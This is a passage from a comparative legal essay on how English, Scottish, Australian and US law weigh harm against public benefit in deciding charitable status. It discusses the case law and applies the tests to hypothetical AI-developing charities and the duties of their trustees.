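In one case, the applicant's main activity was giving an unconventional treatment to people with cancer. OSCR asked for independent, reputable evidence that the treatment could help them, which the applicant could not supply. Other information suggested that the treatment was very experimental and unproven, and some suggested that it could cause serious health problems. OSCR concluded that the activities did not advance health and that the potential harm to patients outweighed any potential benefit to the public.

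OSCR did not have to prove that the treatment had injured anyone, because the applicant had failed to establish the benefit and there was very little for the harm to outweigh. Murdoch worried about this situation, in which weaker evidence of harm is enough because the benefit is doubtful. That is easier to accept here than in his religious example, because the applicant made a medical claim that others could test.

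The other applicant, which provided care and treatment in overseas orphanages, did show a real benefit. It was already running and gave OSCR evidence that it had improved the standard of care. It also disclosed that someone without formal qualifications had performed medical procedures and would continue to do so. OSCR accepted that the purposes were charitable and that the body clearly provided public benefit, but refused the application because of potential disbenefit that "could result in loss of life".

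OSCR's account mentions no child who had died or been injured. The evidence concerned a continuing practice, and the danger of unqualified people carrying out medical procedures is easy to understand. OSCR described the potential for disbenefit as "highly likely", which is ambiguous. If it meant that a death was highly likely, it applied the statute in the ordinary way. If it meant that there was a real possibility of a death, it let the gravity of the harm make up for a lower probability, and it is less obvious that the word "likely" permits this. The example is only a short summary in guidance, so it can't settle the point, but it does show that a regulator refused charitable status to a body with a proven benefit because of a harm that had apparently not yet happened.

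### Possible detriment in Australia

Australia's *Charities Act 2013* has the broadest wording of the three. Under section 6, a purpose is for the public benefit only if achieving it would be of public benefit. The decision-maker must consider all relevant matters, including "any possible, identifiable detriment from the achievement of the purpose" to the general public or a section of it.

"Possible" is wider than "likely", and on a literal reading it covers harm that will probably never happen. "Identifiable" narrows the test, because someone must be able to say what the harm is. A general feeling that a technology is dangerous would presumably not be enough, but a description of how it could injure people might be.

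There are two reasons not to read too much into "possible". First, in the explanatory memorandum, the Parliament of Australia describes the detriment as something that arises from the purpose, or that "would commonly arise" from carrying it out, and a rare accident is not a common result. Second, the Act also uses "possible, identifiable" for private benefits that a body might give its founders or employees, so the phrase may be an instruction to look widely for anything that counts against public benefit, without setting a specially low standard of proof for harm. An Australian court would still have to begin with the Act's own words, which do not exclude a rare harm.

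Unlike English and Scottish law, section 7 of the Act presumes that certain purposes, including relieving sickness, advancing education and advancing religion, are for the public benefit "in the absence of evidence to the contrary". According to the memorandum, if the head of the Australian regulator has reason to believe that there is contrary evidence, the regulator can refuse registration or notify a registered charity that the presumption no longer applies. A charity that has been notified must then show that its purpose is for the public benefit. An objector with credible evidence of harm can therefore shift the burden without having to prove that the harm outweighs the benefit.

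Section 11 separately disqualifies a body if one of its purposes is to break the law, to act against public policy, or to encourage others to do either. The Act's examples of public policy include "the safety of the general public" and national security, but conflict with a government's policy is not enough by itself. Few bodies make it their purpose to endanger the public, so an unwanted danger from otherwise useful work fits more naturally under section 6.

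| | What the decision-maker examines | How likely the harm must be | What evidence is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | Each purpose separately | "Reasonable to expect" | Evidence, not personal views; clear and substantial if the benefit is obvious |
| Scotland | What the body does or intends to do, taken as a whole | Actual or "likely" | An identifiable harm, with clear evidence that the activities cause it |
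| Australia | The achievement of the purpose | "Possible" | An identifiable detriment; contrary evidence can remove the presumption of benefit |

Judging by the wording alone, a remote danger is easiest to raise under the Australian Act. But the Act only requires the decision-maker to consider the danger, and doesn't specify how much weight to give a small chance of a very large harm. The Scottish test is better suited to a danger that comes from how a body operates. English law can sometimes cover such a danger too, as a dispute about a religious trust shows.

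### The Preston Down Trust

The Preston Down Trust belonged to the Plymouth Brethren Christian Church, a branch of the group traditionally called the Exclusive Brethren. The Church's central doctrine is separation from evil, and its members keep somewhat apart from the rest of society. In February 2009 the trustees applied for registration as a test case for other Brethren meeting halls. The Charity Commission's *Application for Registration of the Preston Down Trust* (2014) records how the Commission first refused the application and later accepted it.

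People had made allegations about the Brethren for decades, but these had no legal effect without evidence. In 1981 Mr Justice Walton, a High Court judge, found a similar Brethren trust charitable, remarking that he knew of allegations but could consider only the evidence before him. The Commission also knew of allegations when it refused the Preston Down application in June 2012, but it left them out of its decision because it had no direct evidence. It refused the application because the trust had not shown enough benefit to the wider community.

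The trust appealed, and the parties agreed to pause the tribunal case, which was becoming expensive. The Commission then received a large amount of new material, some from the trust and some unsolicited from members of the public, including former Brethren. It also considered independent expert evidence.

The most serious allegations concerned discipline and the treatment of people who left. Former members described harsh punishments for minor faults and families who lived apart during disciplinary processes and were sometimes permanently divided. Those who left could lose contact with their relatives, and some had depended on the Brethren for a job or a mortgage. There were also complaints that children faced limits on technology at school and could not go to university in the ordinary way.

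The Commission put a summary of the allegations to the trust. The trust replied that some of them must be historic, but acknowledged past mistakes in its disciplinary practices. Some of the evidence was contradictory. For example, an expert's account of expulsion differed from the Brethren's own. The Brethren had no opportunity to comment on the expert's report.

On balance, the Charity Commission found "elements of detriment and harm" that affected the wider community as well as individuals. It considered them "in real danger of outweighing public benefit". It did not decide whether they outweighed it, because nobody had tested the evidence by cross-examination.

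The Commission treated harsh discipline as relevant to charitable status rather than as a matter of management, even though the advancement of religion is a charitable purpose. It relied on a passage in the Upper Tribunal's schools ruling, where the judges said that a court must be able to consider the harm from pursuing an object "in a particular way", even if the same object would clearly be charitable when pursued differently. The Commission also needed to know what the Brethren believed and practised to determine what advancing their form of Christianity involved.

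A Deed of Variation resolved the problem by adding to the trust deed a statement of the Brethren's core doctrine and another called "Faith in Practice". Under the new terms, separation is more moral than physical, and discipline must take account of a person's health, family and finances. People who leave should receive reasonable help if they have depended on the community, and reasonable steps should be taken to let family relationships continue. Former members may attend family funerals. The Commission remained concerned about restricted access to university, but decided that this alone did not prevent registration.

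The new terms bound the trustees, and the Commission could treat a failure to comply as a breach of trust. If the trustees were unable to comply, a cy-près scheme might redirect the property. The Charity Commission's follow-up report, *Preston Down Trust* (2016), examined public access to services, street preaching and involvement in the wider community. The Commission also announced that it was monitoring other Brethren churches and would assess complaints about any of their newly registered halls.

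The Commission quoted the "clear case" standard in its decision but did not find that the objectors had met it. The evidence still changed the outcome, because the Commission would not register the trust without the new deed. Evidence too uncertain to deny a body charitable status may therefore be enough to make it accept binding conditions. However, this trust was less able to resist than an established charity with an obviously useful purpose would have been. It was applying for registration, and the Commission held that a body set up to spread a particular doctrine must show a beneficial effect on the public.

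### When the benefit cannot be proved

Uncertainty about harm tends to protect a charity, because the regulator has little to weigh if an objector cannot prove the harm. But if a court thinks that nobody can prove or disprove a purpose's benefit, it will not recognise the purpose as charitable, however harmless it may be.

The enclosed nuns in *Gilmour v Coats* (1949) lost for this reason. Their priory produced evidence of Catholic teaching that the prayers of people in contemplative religious life were especially effective, and argued that the nuns' way of life edified other Catholics and some people outside the Church. The House of Lords unanimously rejected the claim (Law & Religion UK, *Gilmour v Coats Revisited*, 2016).

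In a passage reproduced in a summary of *Gilmour v Coats*, Lord Simonds asked how he could deny that God might answer the prayers. But his own belief or disbelief had nothing to do with the proof a court needs, and the benefit of the prayers was "manifestly not susceptible of proof". He accepted that advancing religion is generally charitable, but not that a court must therefore take as proved whatever a particular church believes.

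Australia has dealt with this problem by legislation. Under section 10 of its Charities Act, a closed or contemplative order does not have to satisfy the public benefit test if it regularly prays at the request of members of the public. The Australian Parliament thus removed the need to prove that prayer works, a step an English court had no power to take.

Mr Justice Slade took a similar approach to politics in *McGovern v Attorney General*. In 1977, the year Amnesty International won the Nobel Peace Prize, its British trustees set up a trust. He held that the trust was not charitable because its main purposes were political, even though Amnesty's aims have wide support. According to The Philanthropist's *Case Comment* (1983), the organisation worked for the release of prisoners of conscience who had neither used nor advocated violence, and opposed torture and the death penalty.

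The Charity Commission takes its list of political purposes from his judgment. The list covers supporting a party, as well as changing the law or reversing government policy in Britain or abroad. Lord Parker reasoned in 1917 that judges cannot tell whether such a change would do good. The same reasoning applies here, so a body can fail to qualify as a charity even if hardly anyone would call its aims harmful.

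In *Southwood v Attorney General* (2000), the trustees of a project called Prodem wanted to educate the public about militarism and disarmament. They meant to question new forms of militarism in the West and propose ways of moving resources from military to civilian use. The Law Gazette's *Southwood and Another v Attorney-General* reports that the Court of Appeal accepted that peace was generally preferable to war, but could not determine whether promoting one view of how best to secure it was for the public benefit. The court said that trying to do so would usurp the role of government.

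The same reasoning could apply to trusts on either side of the AI debate. A trust to persuade the public that AI is safest if responsible companies build it quickly would resemble Prodem, and so would a trust to persuade the public that everyone should stop building it. A body that builds and provides a useful AI system differs because a court can look for evidence of what the system does for its users. The claim that building it first makes the world safer would be much harder to prove.

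In recent decisions, tribunals have also made applicants bear the risk of doubt about a body's purposes. In *International Foundation for Therapeutic and Counselling Choice v Charity Commission* (2025), the First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against the Commission's decisions, considered a body that wanted to offer counselling and promote its Christian views on sexuality. The tribunal dismissed the appeal mainly because the body had a political purpose. It also found that the health purpose failed the public benefit test, partly because using counsellors who were unequivocally committed to the body's beliefs "raised a risk of coercion".

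The Commission submitted no witness statements, and the tribunal did not identify anyone the counsellors had coerced. It inferred the risk from how the service would operate. This seems a fairly low standard for harm, but the tribunal also relied on the promotion of beliefs and the political side of the work, so the risk may not have been decisive. In any case, First-tier decisions do not bind later tribunals.

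*Andrea Centore & Anor v The Charity Commission for England and Wales* (2026) concerned a research network studying esoteric practices such as alchemy and astrology. The First-tier Tribunal recited the 1947 weighing test, but harm was not at issue. It dismissed the appeal because the purpose was too uncertain and the evidence suggested private benefit. The applicants had to prove their case on the balance of probabilities, and the tribunal said it must refuse registration if they could not resolve a doubt or ambiguity.

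The tribunal also rejected the idea that the Commission could register the network first and police it afterwards. The Commission had relied on its power to police the Preston Down Trust, but only after the trustees agreed to put their obligations into the deed. On the tribunal's approach, an applicant whose purpose leaves real doubt about public benefit must resolve that doubt before registration, and cannot do so by promising to behave well later.

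## When a good purpose is pursued in a harmful way

An English charity that does something harmful usually remains a charity. Under the Charities Act, its status depends on the purposes for which it was "established", which the Upper Tribunal took to mean what the founders set the body up to do. The tribunal said a body's status "depends on what it was established to do not on what it does", so how the body works and whether it later departs from its purposes are separate matters.

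Harmful conduct normally counts against the trustees rather than the organisation's charitable status. Trustees have a duty to carry out the charity's purposes for the public benefit, and if they don't, a court can call them to account and compel them to do so. This makes some sense, because if misconduct ended charitable status, trustees could escape oversight by the regulator and the Attorney General through serious enough misconduct.

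In a case about the Educational Grants Association, Lord Denning thought a court could consider what a body had done since its foundation when deciding whether it was a charity. The Association's object was to advance education. It drew most of its income from a single company, and between 75 and 85 per cent of its spending went on educating the children of that company's employees. The Upper Tribunal rejected Denning's approach because he had borrowed it from contract law, where it had turned out to be wrong.

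As the Charity Commission explains in its analysis of the law, the Court of Appeal nevertheless refused the association tax exemption on the income it spent on employees' children, because the association had not applied that money for charitable purposes only. A charity can therefore lose tax relief on money it misapplies while keeping its stated purpose and its charitable status.

### A harmful method written into the purpose

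Lord Simonds's bequest for the poor is the main exception, because the donor required the trustees to use only the injurious method. If the will had left money to relieve poverty without that condition, trustees who chose a bad method could switch to a better one, and a court could make them. With the condition, nobody can carry out the gift without causing the harm, so the harm results from the purpose itself and the gift is not charitable.

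The Upper Tribunal put the point more broadly in the passage that the Charity Commission used in the Preston Down case. The judges referred there to the harm of pursuing an object in a particular way, but did not say that the founding document must prescribe that way. Read literally, the passage would let an objector challenge a charity's status over almost any harmful practice, which is hard to reconcile with the same judges' view that status does not depend on what a charity does.

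The two statements are consistent if the harmful way of working must be part of what the body exists to do, either because its constitution requires it or because the body has no other realistic way to operate. This reading is supported by the judges' example of a new school that has a vaguely drafted constitution and clearly could never operate without charging every pupil full fees. Its documents would not exclude the poor, but the circumstances might show that the school could never operate for the public benefit, in which case it would not be a charity.

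Mr Justice Briggs said something similar in *Catholic Care*, a case about a Catholic charity and discrimination on grounds of sexual orientation. In a passage the Charity Commission quotes, he said that a body qualifies as a charity only if its activities yield a net public benefit after allowing for "any disbenefit arising from its modus operandi", or way of working. This wording suggests a test of conduct, but his example of how an existing charity might lose its status was one that tried to adopt unjustified discrimination "by amendment of its objects", which would make the harmful method part of its purpose.

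### What activities can reveal

If a body has no written constitution, or an incomplete one, a court considers all the evidence of its purpose, including its activities. In *Re Resch*, the judges worked out the purposes of St Vincent's Private Hospital partly from how it charged its patients and what it did for the community. If the constitution states the purposes clearly, the founders' motives are irrelevant, and courts do not normally admit evidence of the body's later activities.

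It may be unclear whether a stated purpose is charitable. Lord Justice Buckley contrasted a body set up to promote Christianity, whose purpose is obviously charitable, with one set up to spread a particular doctrine. In the second case, a court might need evidence of what the doctrine was and what would follow from spreading it. The court can examine the body's activities to predict what pursuing the stated purpose would lead to, but it doesn't rewrite the body's constitution to match those activities.

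Bodies with short and ambitious objects are the most exposed to this kind of inquiry. "Advancing AI" could mean publishing research on how to make models safe or racing to build the most powerful one, and a regulator could reasonably look at the body's work to see which. Years of consistent practice, supported by the body's own plans, would be much better evidence of its purpose than a single bad decision, which would show very little.

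### When an established purpose turns out to be harmful

A purpose may look beneficial when the charity begins and prove harmful later, as people learn more. Lord Simonds thought that a new gift for such a purpose would fail unless the donor had a wider charitable intention, but he said that an existing charitable trust does not fail. If its purpose turns out to be "truly detrimental to the community", the trustees have a duty to apply for a cy-près scheme to redirect the property.

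He discussed some old gifts to the poor that later came to be seen as harmful. In 1640 a man left land to pay £50 a year to four charitable objects, including doles, or handouts. By 1866 there was surplus income, but judges had come to think that doles harmed a parish, and the court refused to spend the surplus on them. In Kensington, a small fund for the "most poor and needy" grew as land values rose, and the Charity Commissioners of the day, who also thought doles harmful, made a scheme for the money. Lord Greene, the dissenting judge in the Court of Appeal, had cited these cases in the Society's favour, apparently because the original gifts had stayed valid. Lord Simonds replied that a court of 1640 might not have upheld the gift if it had believed that doles did harm.

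The modern rules are in Part 6 of the Charities Act 2011, *Cy-près powers and assistance and supervision of charities by court and Commission* (2022). Section 62 lists the circumstances in which a court or the Commission can alter a charity's original purposes. One is that those purposes have ceased to be charitable in law because they are "useless or harmful to the community". Section 61 obliges trustees to take steps towards a scheme when the case requires one.

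This wording helps to reconcile Lord Simonds with the Upper Tribunal, which said that an institution is "no longer" charitable once objectors have made out a clear case of harm. The purpose stops being charitable, but the property remains committed to charity, and the scheme gives it a new purpose. The tribunal's judges apparently saw no conflict, since they quoted Lord Simonds on this point and thought they agreed with him. They also mentioned a rule in the Charities Act 1993 that treated any body on the register as a charity for every purpose except correcting the register, so a registered charity did not automatically stop being one when somebody discovered that its work was harmful.

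A body that was never a charity is in some ways better off. After the House of Lords ruled against it, the Anti-Vivisection Society had to pay income tax but kept its funds and its cause. The Lords had overruled the decision on which its charitable status rested, and the Society had not argued that its funds should go to some other charitable purpose, an argument Lord Simonds said he would not have entertained. The result is still slightly odd, because the Society had held charitable status for more than five decades, as Radan notes, and might have seemed an established charity of the kind Lord Simonds described.

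If a charity's purpose was sound at first but later became harmful, its trustees cannot give up charitable status and keep pursuing that purpose. They have to let the property go to a different charitable purpose, even if they still believe in the old one.

They also do not control what the new purpose will be. Under section 67, the court or the Commission considers the spirit of the original gift, the desirability of staying close to its purposes, and the need for purposes that are suitable and effective in current conditions. *Zedra Fiduciary Services UK Ltd v Attorney General*, a 2023 Court of Appeal case, concerned a fund that Gaspard Farrer conceived in 1927 to pay off the National Debt. After a judge found that the trusts could not be achieved, the trustee and the Attorney General proposed rival schemes. The judge preferred the Attorney General's, and the trustee appealed.

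Trustees do not have to apply for a scheme at the first obstacle. The Upper Tribunal said that a temporary inability to operate for the public benefit may not be fatal, and that the issue is whether the original character of the institution has been "blotted out". A charity that cannot safely release its newest model this year might be able to next year, and could do other useful work in the meantime.

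### What trustees must do about risk

The Charity Commission's guidance on running a charity, known as PB2, treats managing risk as part of trustees' legal duty to carry out their charity's purposes for the public benefit. The risks include harm to the general public as well as to the charity's beneficiaries. Trustees should identify and minimise these risks, and whatever harm remains possible should be no more than "a minor consequence" of the charity's work.

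The Commission uses "should" for good practice and "must" for specific legal requirements, so these steps are not rigid rules. But trustees have to know the guidance, take it into account and have good reasons for departing from it. Mass death would be difficult to describe as a minor consequence, and trustees who accepted a real risk of it would need very good reasons.

PB2 also gives trustees a good deal of freedom. There is often no single right decision, and neither the courts nor the Commission will choose for trustees who stay within the range of decisions they could properly make. To stay within it, trustees must act in good faith and for the charity's purposes, consider everything relevant and disregard what is irrelevant. If the board of an AI charity reads its safety team's warnings, takes outside advice and releases a model with safeguards, it may have acted properly even if the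 model later does harm. A board that never asked for the test results has probably breached its duty, whatever the outcome.

When trustees get this wrong, the Commission first expects them to put it right. It decides how much time to give them and whether to take regulatory action. Once it has opened a formal inquiry, it has statutory powers to suspend or remove trustees for misconduct or mismanagement, appoint an interim manager, and order a charity not to take a step that would amount to misconduct. Such an order could, in principle, stop a planned release. A court can also compel trustees to follow the charity's purposes.

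The body remains a charity throughout. The Commission infers that the purpose itself is at fault only in rare cases, where nobody can carry it out for the public benefit any longer, or nobody ever could. The Commission then tries to help the trustees redefine it. If they cannot fix the problem, the body is not a charity.

### Tests of conduct in Scotland and the United States

Section 7 of the *Charities and Trustee Investment (Scotland) Act 2005* requires a Scottish charity to have only charitable purposes and to provide public benefit. An applicant can rely on the benefit it intends to provide, but a body already on the register must be providing it. Because OSCR, the Scottish charity regulator, weighs the harm from a body's work against that benefit, a registered charity can lose its status through a harmful practice.

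OSCR's *Meeting the Charity Test* applies this test both to organisations seeking to become charities and to existing charities. If an existing charity acted recklessly once, OSCR would have to weigh that act together with everything else the charity does. A long record of useful work might outweigh a contained accident, but would be very unlikely to outweigh a catastrophe.

The American operational test also concerns conduct, but in a different way. In the leading case, *Better Business Bureau v. United States* (1945), a bureau in Washington claimed exemption from social security taxes as an educational organisation. The bureau educated the public, for example by warning people about fraud, but the Supreme Court found that it also worked to promote a profitable business community. The Court held that one substantial non-educational purpose destroys a body's exemption, regardless of the number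 or importance of its educational purposes.

Courts now apply the same rule to charities generally. EY's *Organization's tax-exempt status revoked for failing to operate exclusively for charitable purposes* (2026) describes a recent example, the Milk Saving Starving Children Foundation. Its founders set it up in Pennsylvania in 2001 to buy powdered milk for starving children. When the IRS examined it in 2018, it had distributed no milk for several years and was running a coffee shop called Café Beignet and an annual golf tournament. In the year to June 2018 it took in $26,447, mainly from the café, rent and golf, and none of its reported expenses were related to feeding children. In January 2026 the Tax Court upheld the IRS's decision to revoke its tax exemption.

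In England the foundation's purpose would still have been charitable, and the regulator would have told the trustees to carry it out by buying milk. In America the stated purpose was not enough to keep the exemption, because an organisation has to meet the operational test in every tax year.

But nobody suggested that the café had harmed anyone. A dangerous experiment may still further an exempt scientific purpose, so harm is relevant mainly as evidence of purpose. If a charity releases a model over its safety team's objections because it wants the revenue, the release may help to show a substantial commercial purpose. If its managers sincerely believe, and have reason to believe, that the release advances science, the danger alone does not obviously make the activity non-exempt. An objector would then have to rely on public policy or illegality.

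### Three versions of an AI charity

If a charity's founders write that its purpose is "to advance AI for humanity's benefit", an English court would probably treat this as a scientific purpose, perhaps after looking at the planned work to see what "advance" means. The words about humanity help the charity's case because they exclude harmful ways of advancing AI, though they don't prove that there will be a benefit. If the rest of the document shows that the founders intended to create a charity, a court may also read the purpose as limited to what is charitable. An objector would have to show that advancing AI does more harm than good however carefully the trustees do it, which would be extremely difficult.

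Suppose instead that the founders write "to advance AI by releasing every model at once". The trustees then cannot hold back a dangerous model or wait for safety test results, which raises the same problem as Lord Simonds's bequest for poor relief. An objector needs a clear case only against the policy of releasing everything, not against AI as a whole. PB2 would be of little use to the trustees, because the most obvious way to reduce the risk would be to delay a release, which their constitution forbids.

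The result might change over time. If the charity's models could do little damage when the founders wrote its purpose, immediate release might be good for research, and the purpose could be charitable. As the models became more capable, the same wording might require releases that were seriously harmful. The trustees would then have to seek a scheme, and the court could keep the aim of advancing AI while removing the duty to release every model. If the evidence of harm was clear from the start, the body would never have been a charity, and there might be no charitable property for a scheme to redirect.

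In the United States, the charity's articles would require immediate release, so the operational test would add little. The IRS would have to argue that the purpose itself was not charitable.

Finally, suppose a charity's purpose is "to advance AI for humanity's benefit", and its board recklessly releases one dangerous model. In England it is still a charity, and the legal case is against the board. In Scotland OSCR could reconsider its charitable status, but would have to weigh the harm against the benefit of all the charity's other work. In the United States the answer would depend on why the board released the model and how much of the charity's activity the release made up.

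If the board then released every later model without testing, an English objector might argue that this conduct revealed the charity's real purpose. That argument would be difficult because the constitution's wording is clear, and courts do not normally use later conduct to reinterpret it. The Commission would find it much easier to remove the trustees than to show that the organisation was not a charity.

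## The American public policy doctrine

American courts held that an anti-vivisection society was charitable fourteen years before the House of Lords considered one. They did not ask whether the American society's success would do more harm than good. Under the rule that American courts developed later, a charity can also lose its tax exemption, but an objector has to show that the charity offends a settled national policy, and proof of serious harm is not enough.

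### The anti-vivisection societies

A. Sydney Logan left more than $200,000 to the American Anti-Vivisection Society of Philadelphia. The society began in 1883 to restrict experiments on animals, but by 1889 it wanted to abolish them. Its English counterpart had similarly moved from protection to abolition. Logan's executor claimed that the gift was exempt from estate tax, but the tax authorities rejected the claim.

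The executor went first to the Board of Tax Appeals, whose majority reasoned much as the English tax commissioners would a decade later. Lansdon (1932), in *Pennsylvania Co. for Ins., etc. v. Commissioner*, described how animal research had helped medicine. A meningitis antitoxin, for example, had cut the death rate from more than 75 per cent to less than 25, and developing it had taken 100 guinea pigs and 25 monkeys. Lansdon said an exemption would make the government contribute to "a movement inimical to the safety and health of the people". His formal ground was narrower: cruelty in law means needless suffering, and vivisection is necessary, so a society against vivisection does not exist to prevent cruelty. Two members agreed with that ground but thought it "probably improper" to discuss the general wisdom of vivisection.

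The federal appeal court in Washington reversed the decision. Groner (1933), in *Pennsylvania Co. for Insurance on Lives & Granting of Annuities v. Helvering*, relied on *Foveaux*, which was still good law in England. The tax authorities pointed out that the government approved of animal experiments and sponsored some. Groner answered that this did not require the court to condemn people who disagreed. He reasoned that science changes, and that public criticism might end brutal experiments without any loss to research. It was enough that some good might come of the society's work, unless its object violated "a public law or a fixed custom having the effect of law".

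A Massachusetts judge gave the medical evidence even less weight. Philip Peabody's will divided the residue of an estate between an animal welfare society, the New England Anti-Vivisection Society and the Freethinkers of America, and each received $38,974.20. The tax authorities accepted only the gift to the animal welfare society as charitable. Ford (1938), in *Old Colony Trust Co. v. Welch*, held that the anti-vivisection society was charitable too, because teaching people not to inflict pain improves their morals. It did not matter "one iota" that conscientious doctors believed in animal experiments. The society had sponsored three bills to exempt dogs from vivisection, but Ford considered this incidental to its main work. He held that the Freethinkers were not charitable because they spent most of their effort on lawsuits about the separation of church and state.

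Both societies won, and the one tribunal that discussed the harm to medicine at length was overruled. Groner and Ford treated a purpose of a generally beneficial kind as charitable even if informed people thought it mistaken, as Chitty had in *Foveaux* and as Lord Porter would in 1947. Groner's exception for purposes that violate the law or something close to it became much more important when the IRS had to decide what to do about segregated schools.

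### Green v. Connally and the 1971 ruling

In 1969 a group of Black taxpayers and their children sued to stop the IRS from exempting private schools in Mississippi that excluded Black pupils. The IRS was then granting exemption to private schools regardless of their racial policies. In January 1970 a three-judge court temporarily barred it from granting exemption to the Mississippi schools. In July, with the case still undecided, the IRS announced that it could no longer justify the exemption for any private school that practised racial discrimination.

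The final judgment, *Green v. Connally*, came in June 1971. As the Congressional Research Service explains, Leventhal's court saw merit in reading the exemption in light of the common law of charity, but took federal policy as its "ultimate criterion". Courts already assumed that Congress does not intend tax benefits to support conduct that is illegal or contrary to public policy. In 1958, for instance, the Supreme Court had refused to let a trucking company deduct fines for overweight trucks. *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954) had held segregation in public schools unconstitutional, and Leventhal's court found a federal policy against supporting segregated schools in the cases that followed it, in the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and ultimately in Congress's power to enforce the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery.

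The IRS gave a slightly different reason when it formally adopted the rule. *Rev. Rul. 71-447* (1971), a published statement of how the agency interprets the tax code, relies on the law of trusts. Under the ruling, a school must be a charity at common law to qualify for exemption, and a trust is not charitable if its purpose is contrary to public policy, even when no law forbids that purpose. Under Leventhal's approach, a court asks whether a tax benefit would frustrate federal policy, while under the IRS's approach it asks whether the school is a charity at all. The two approaches will usually lead to the same result, but the IRS's lets a judge look beyond federal statutes to what the community regards as beneficial.

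The 1971 ruling is a weaker example of lawful conduct violating public policy than it seems, because some of the conduct that the IRS treated as lawful was already unlawful. In *Runyon v. McCrary* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a civil rights statute dating from 1866 barred private schools from refusing applicants because of their race. The Court did not decide whether the statute also applied to schools that did so for religious reasons.

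### Two schools at the Supreme Court

Bob Jones University, in Greenville, South Carolina, taught about 5,000 students, from kindergarten to graduate school. Its sponsors sincerely believed that the Bible forbids interracial dating and marriage. The opinion in the Reagan Library's *JGR/Bob Jones University Decision (2)*, a file John G. Roberts kept as a White House lawyer, describes how the university's rules changed. The university admitted no Black students until 1971. It then accepted Black applicants who had married within their race, and from May 1975 it also accepted unmarried ones. But it expelled students who dated or married outside their race, or who encouraged others to break the dating rules.

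The IRS revoked the university's exemption in 1976, retroactive to December 1970. When the university sued for a $21 refund, the government counterclaimed for $489,675.59 in unpaid unemployment taxes, plus interest.

The other school, Goldsboro Christian Schools in North Carolina, taught children up to the end of high school. Since its incorporation in 1963 it had discriminated by accepting only white pupils, with occasional exceptions for children with one white parent. It too based its policy on its reading of the Bible. The state was satisfied with its teaching of secular subjects. The IRS had never ruled that Goldsboro was exempt, so the issue in its case was whether it had ever qualified.

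After the Supreme Court agreed to hear both cases, the Reagan administration decided the schools were right about the tax code. It told the Court that the Treasury would withdraw the 1971 ruling and recognise the schools as exempt, which would have ended the dispute. A federal appeal court then barred the government from exempting any school that discriminated by race. The administration dropped its request to dismiss the cases but still maintained that the IRS had lacked authority to make the ruling. Princeton University's *Bob Jones University v. United States* recounts that the justices appointed William T. Coleman, a prominent Black lawyer and former cabinet member, to argue the case the government had abandoned.

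### The common-law reading of "charitable"

Congress exempted bodies organised for "religious, charitable ... or educational purposes", and the schools argued from the word "or" that an educational body need not also be charitable. In the Supreme Court's *Bob Jones University v. United States*, Chief Justice Burger thought this literal reading would defeat the purpose of the statute.

Burger relied partly on section 170 of the tax code, which lets donors deduct gifts to a nearly identical list of bodies. Congress called all these gifts, including those to schools, "charitable contributions". He also relied on the history of charitable trusts. When Congress created the first exemption in 1894, courts already protected these trusts because they benefited the public, but refused to protect those that violated the law or public policy. Burger concluded that Congress had written the exemption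 with both principles in mind.

A body must therefore do more than fit a category on the statutory list. In Burger's words, it must "demonstrably serve and be in harmony with the public interest", and its purpose must not be so at odds with "the common community conscience" that it undermines any benefit the body might otherwise provide.

Taken alone, these phrases would give the IRS very wide power. Burger limited it by saying that a body should lose charitable status only where there can be "no doubt" that its activity is contrary to a fundamental public policy. He repeated the condition later in the opinion, and called these determinations sensitive because of what they mean for the institutions. His standard restricts the IRS more than the agency's own earlier test in *Rev. Rul. 75-231*, under which a body fails if one can "reasonably" classify the manner of its activities as contrary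 to well-established federal policy. Reasonable people can classify a borderline case either way, so the earlier test would have let the IRS act in cases where Burger's standard does not allow it.

### Evidence from three branches of government

Burger easily found a fundamental policy against racial discrimination in education, citing evidence from each branch of the federal government.

He cited *Brown* and what he called an unbroken line of later court cases. In one of them, *Norwood v. Harrison* (1973), the justices had said that a discriminatory private school performs an important educational function, but that its discrimination influences the whole educational process. He also cited four acts of Congress: the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the Voting Rights Act, the fair housing law of 1968 and a statute on aid to schools. The presidential actions he cited began before *Brown*, with Truman's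 orders against discrimination in federal employment and the military draft. Eisenhower sent troops to enforce school desegregation in 1957, and Kennedy issued an order on housing in 1962.

This evidence covers more than thirty years and presidents of both parties, and much of it has nothing to do with private schools or tax. Burger inferred a policy from many consistent official acts and did not require a statute directed at the exact conduct. He also accepted that the policy was fairly recent. Segregated schools would not have offended public policy in 1894, he said, but a court has to apply contemporary standards.

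He also relied on Congress's reaction to the 1971 ruling. Members had introduced at least 13 bills to overturn it, and none had left committee. Courts seldom read much into a failure to legislate, but Congress had held hearings on this issue and had amended the exemption in other ways since the ruling. In 1976 it denied exemption to social clubs with racially discriminatory policies, and the committee reports on that law mentioned *Green v. Connally* with approval.

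The schools argued that, whatever the tax code meant, the Constitution protected religious practice. Burger replied that losing the exemption would hurt them but not prevent them from observing their beliefs, and that the government's interest in ending racial discrimination in education substantially outweighed that burden. In a footnote he added that the case concerned religious schools, not churches.

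### Powell's concurrence and Rehnquist's dissent

Eight of the nine justices ruled against the schools. Justice Powell, one of the eight, accepted the ruling on religious freedom but disliked most of the reasoning. He might well have read the statute as the schools did if the question had been new, but a decade of acceptance, and especially what Congress had done about social clubs, persuaded him otherwise.

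More than 106,000 exempt bodies had filed returns in 1981, and Powell found it impossible to believe that all or even most of them could prove that they served the public interest, as Burger's test required. He was also unwilling to say that the two schools did no good. They taught largely secular subjects and awarded secular degrees, so they plainly provided some education.

Powell was more troubled by an "element of conformity". If an exempt body must be in harmony with the public interest and must not oppose the declared position of the whole government, its main job seems to be carrying out official policy. Powell thought exemption did nearly the opposite, because it helps private groups limit the influence of official orthodoxy. He showed how far exempt bodies disagreed with one another by picking names from the IRS's list, including Planned Parenthood and the National Right to Life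 Educational Foundation, as well as the Union of Concerned Scientists Fund and Scientists and Engineers for Secure Energy. At least one member of each pair must at times disagree with government policy.

Powell wanted Congress to weigh these interests. He said the IRS exists to collect revenue and should not decide which public policies are fundamental. Burger answered in a footnote that the majority had given it no such power. This answer is not entirely convincing, because Burger also said that the IRS must decide in the first instance whether a body's activities violate public policy so seriously that it is not charitable. The agency can't do that without forming a view of which policies are fundamental, even if a court later corrects it.

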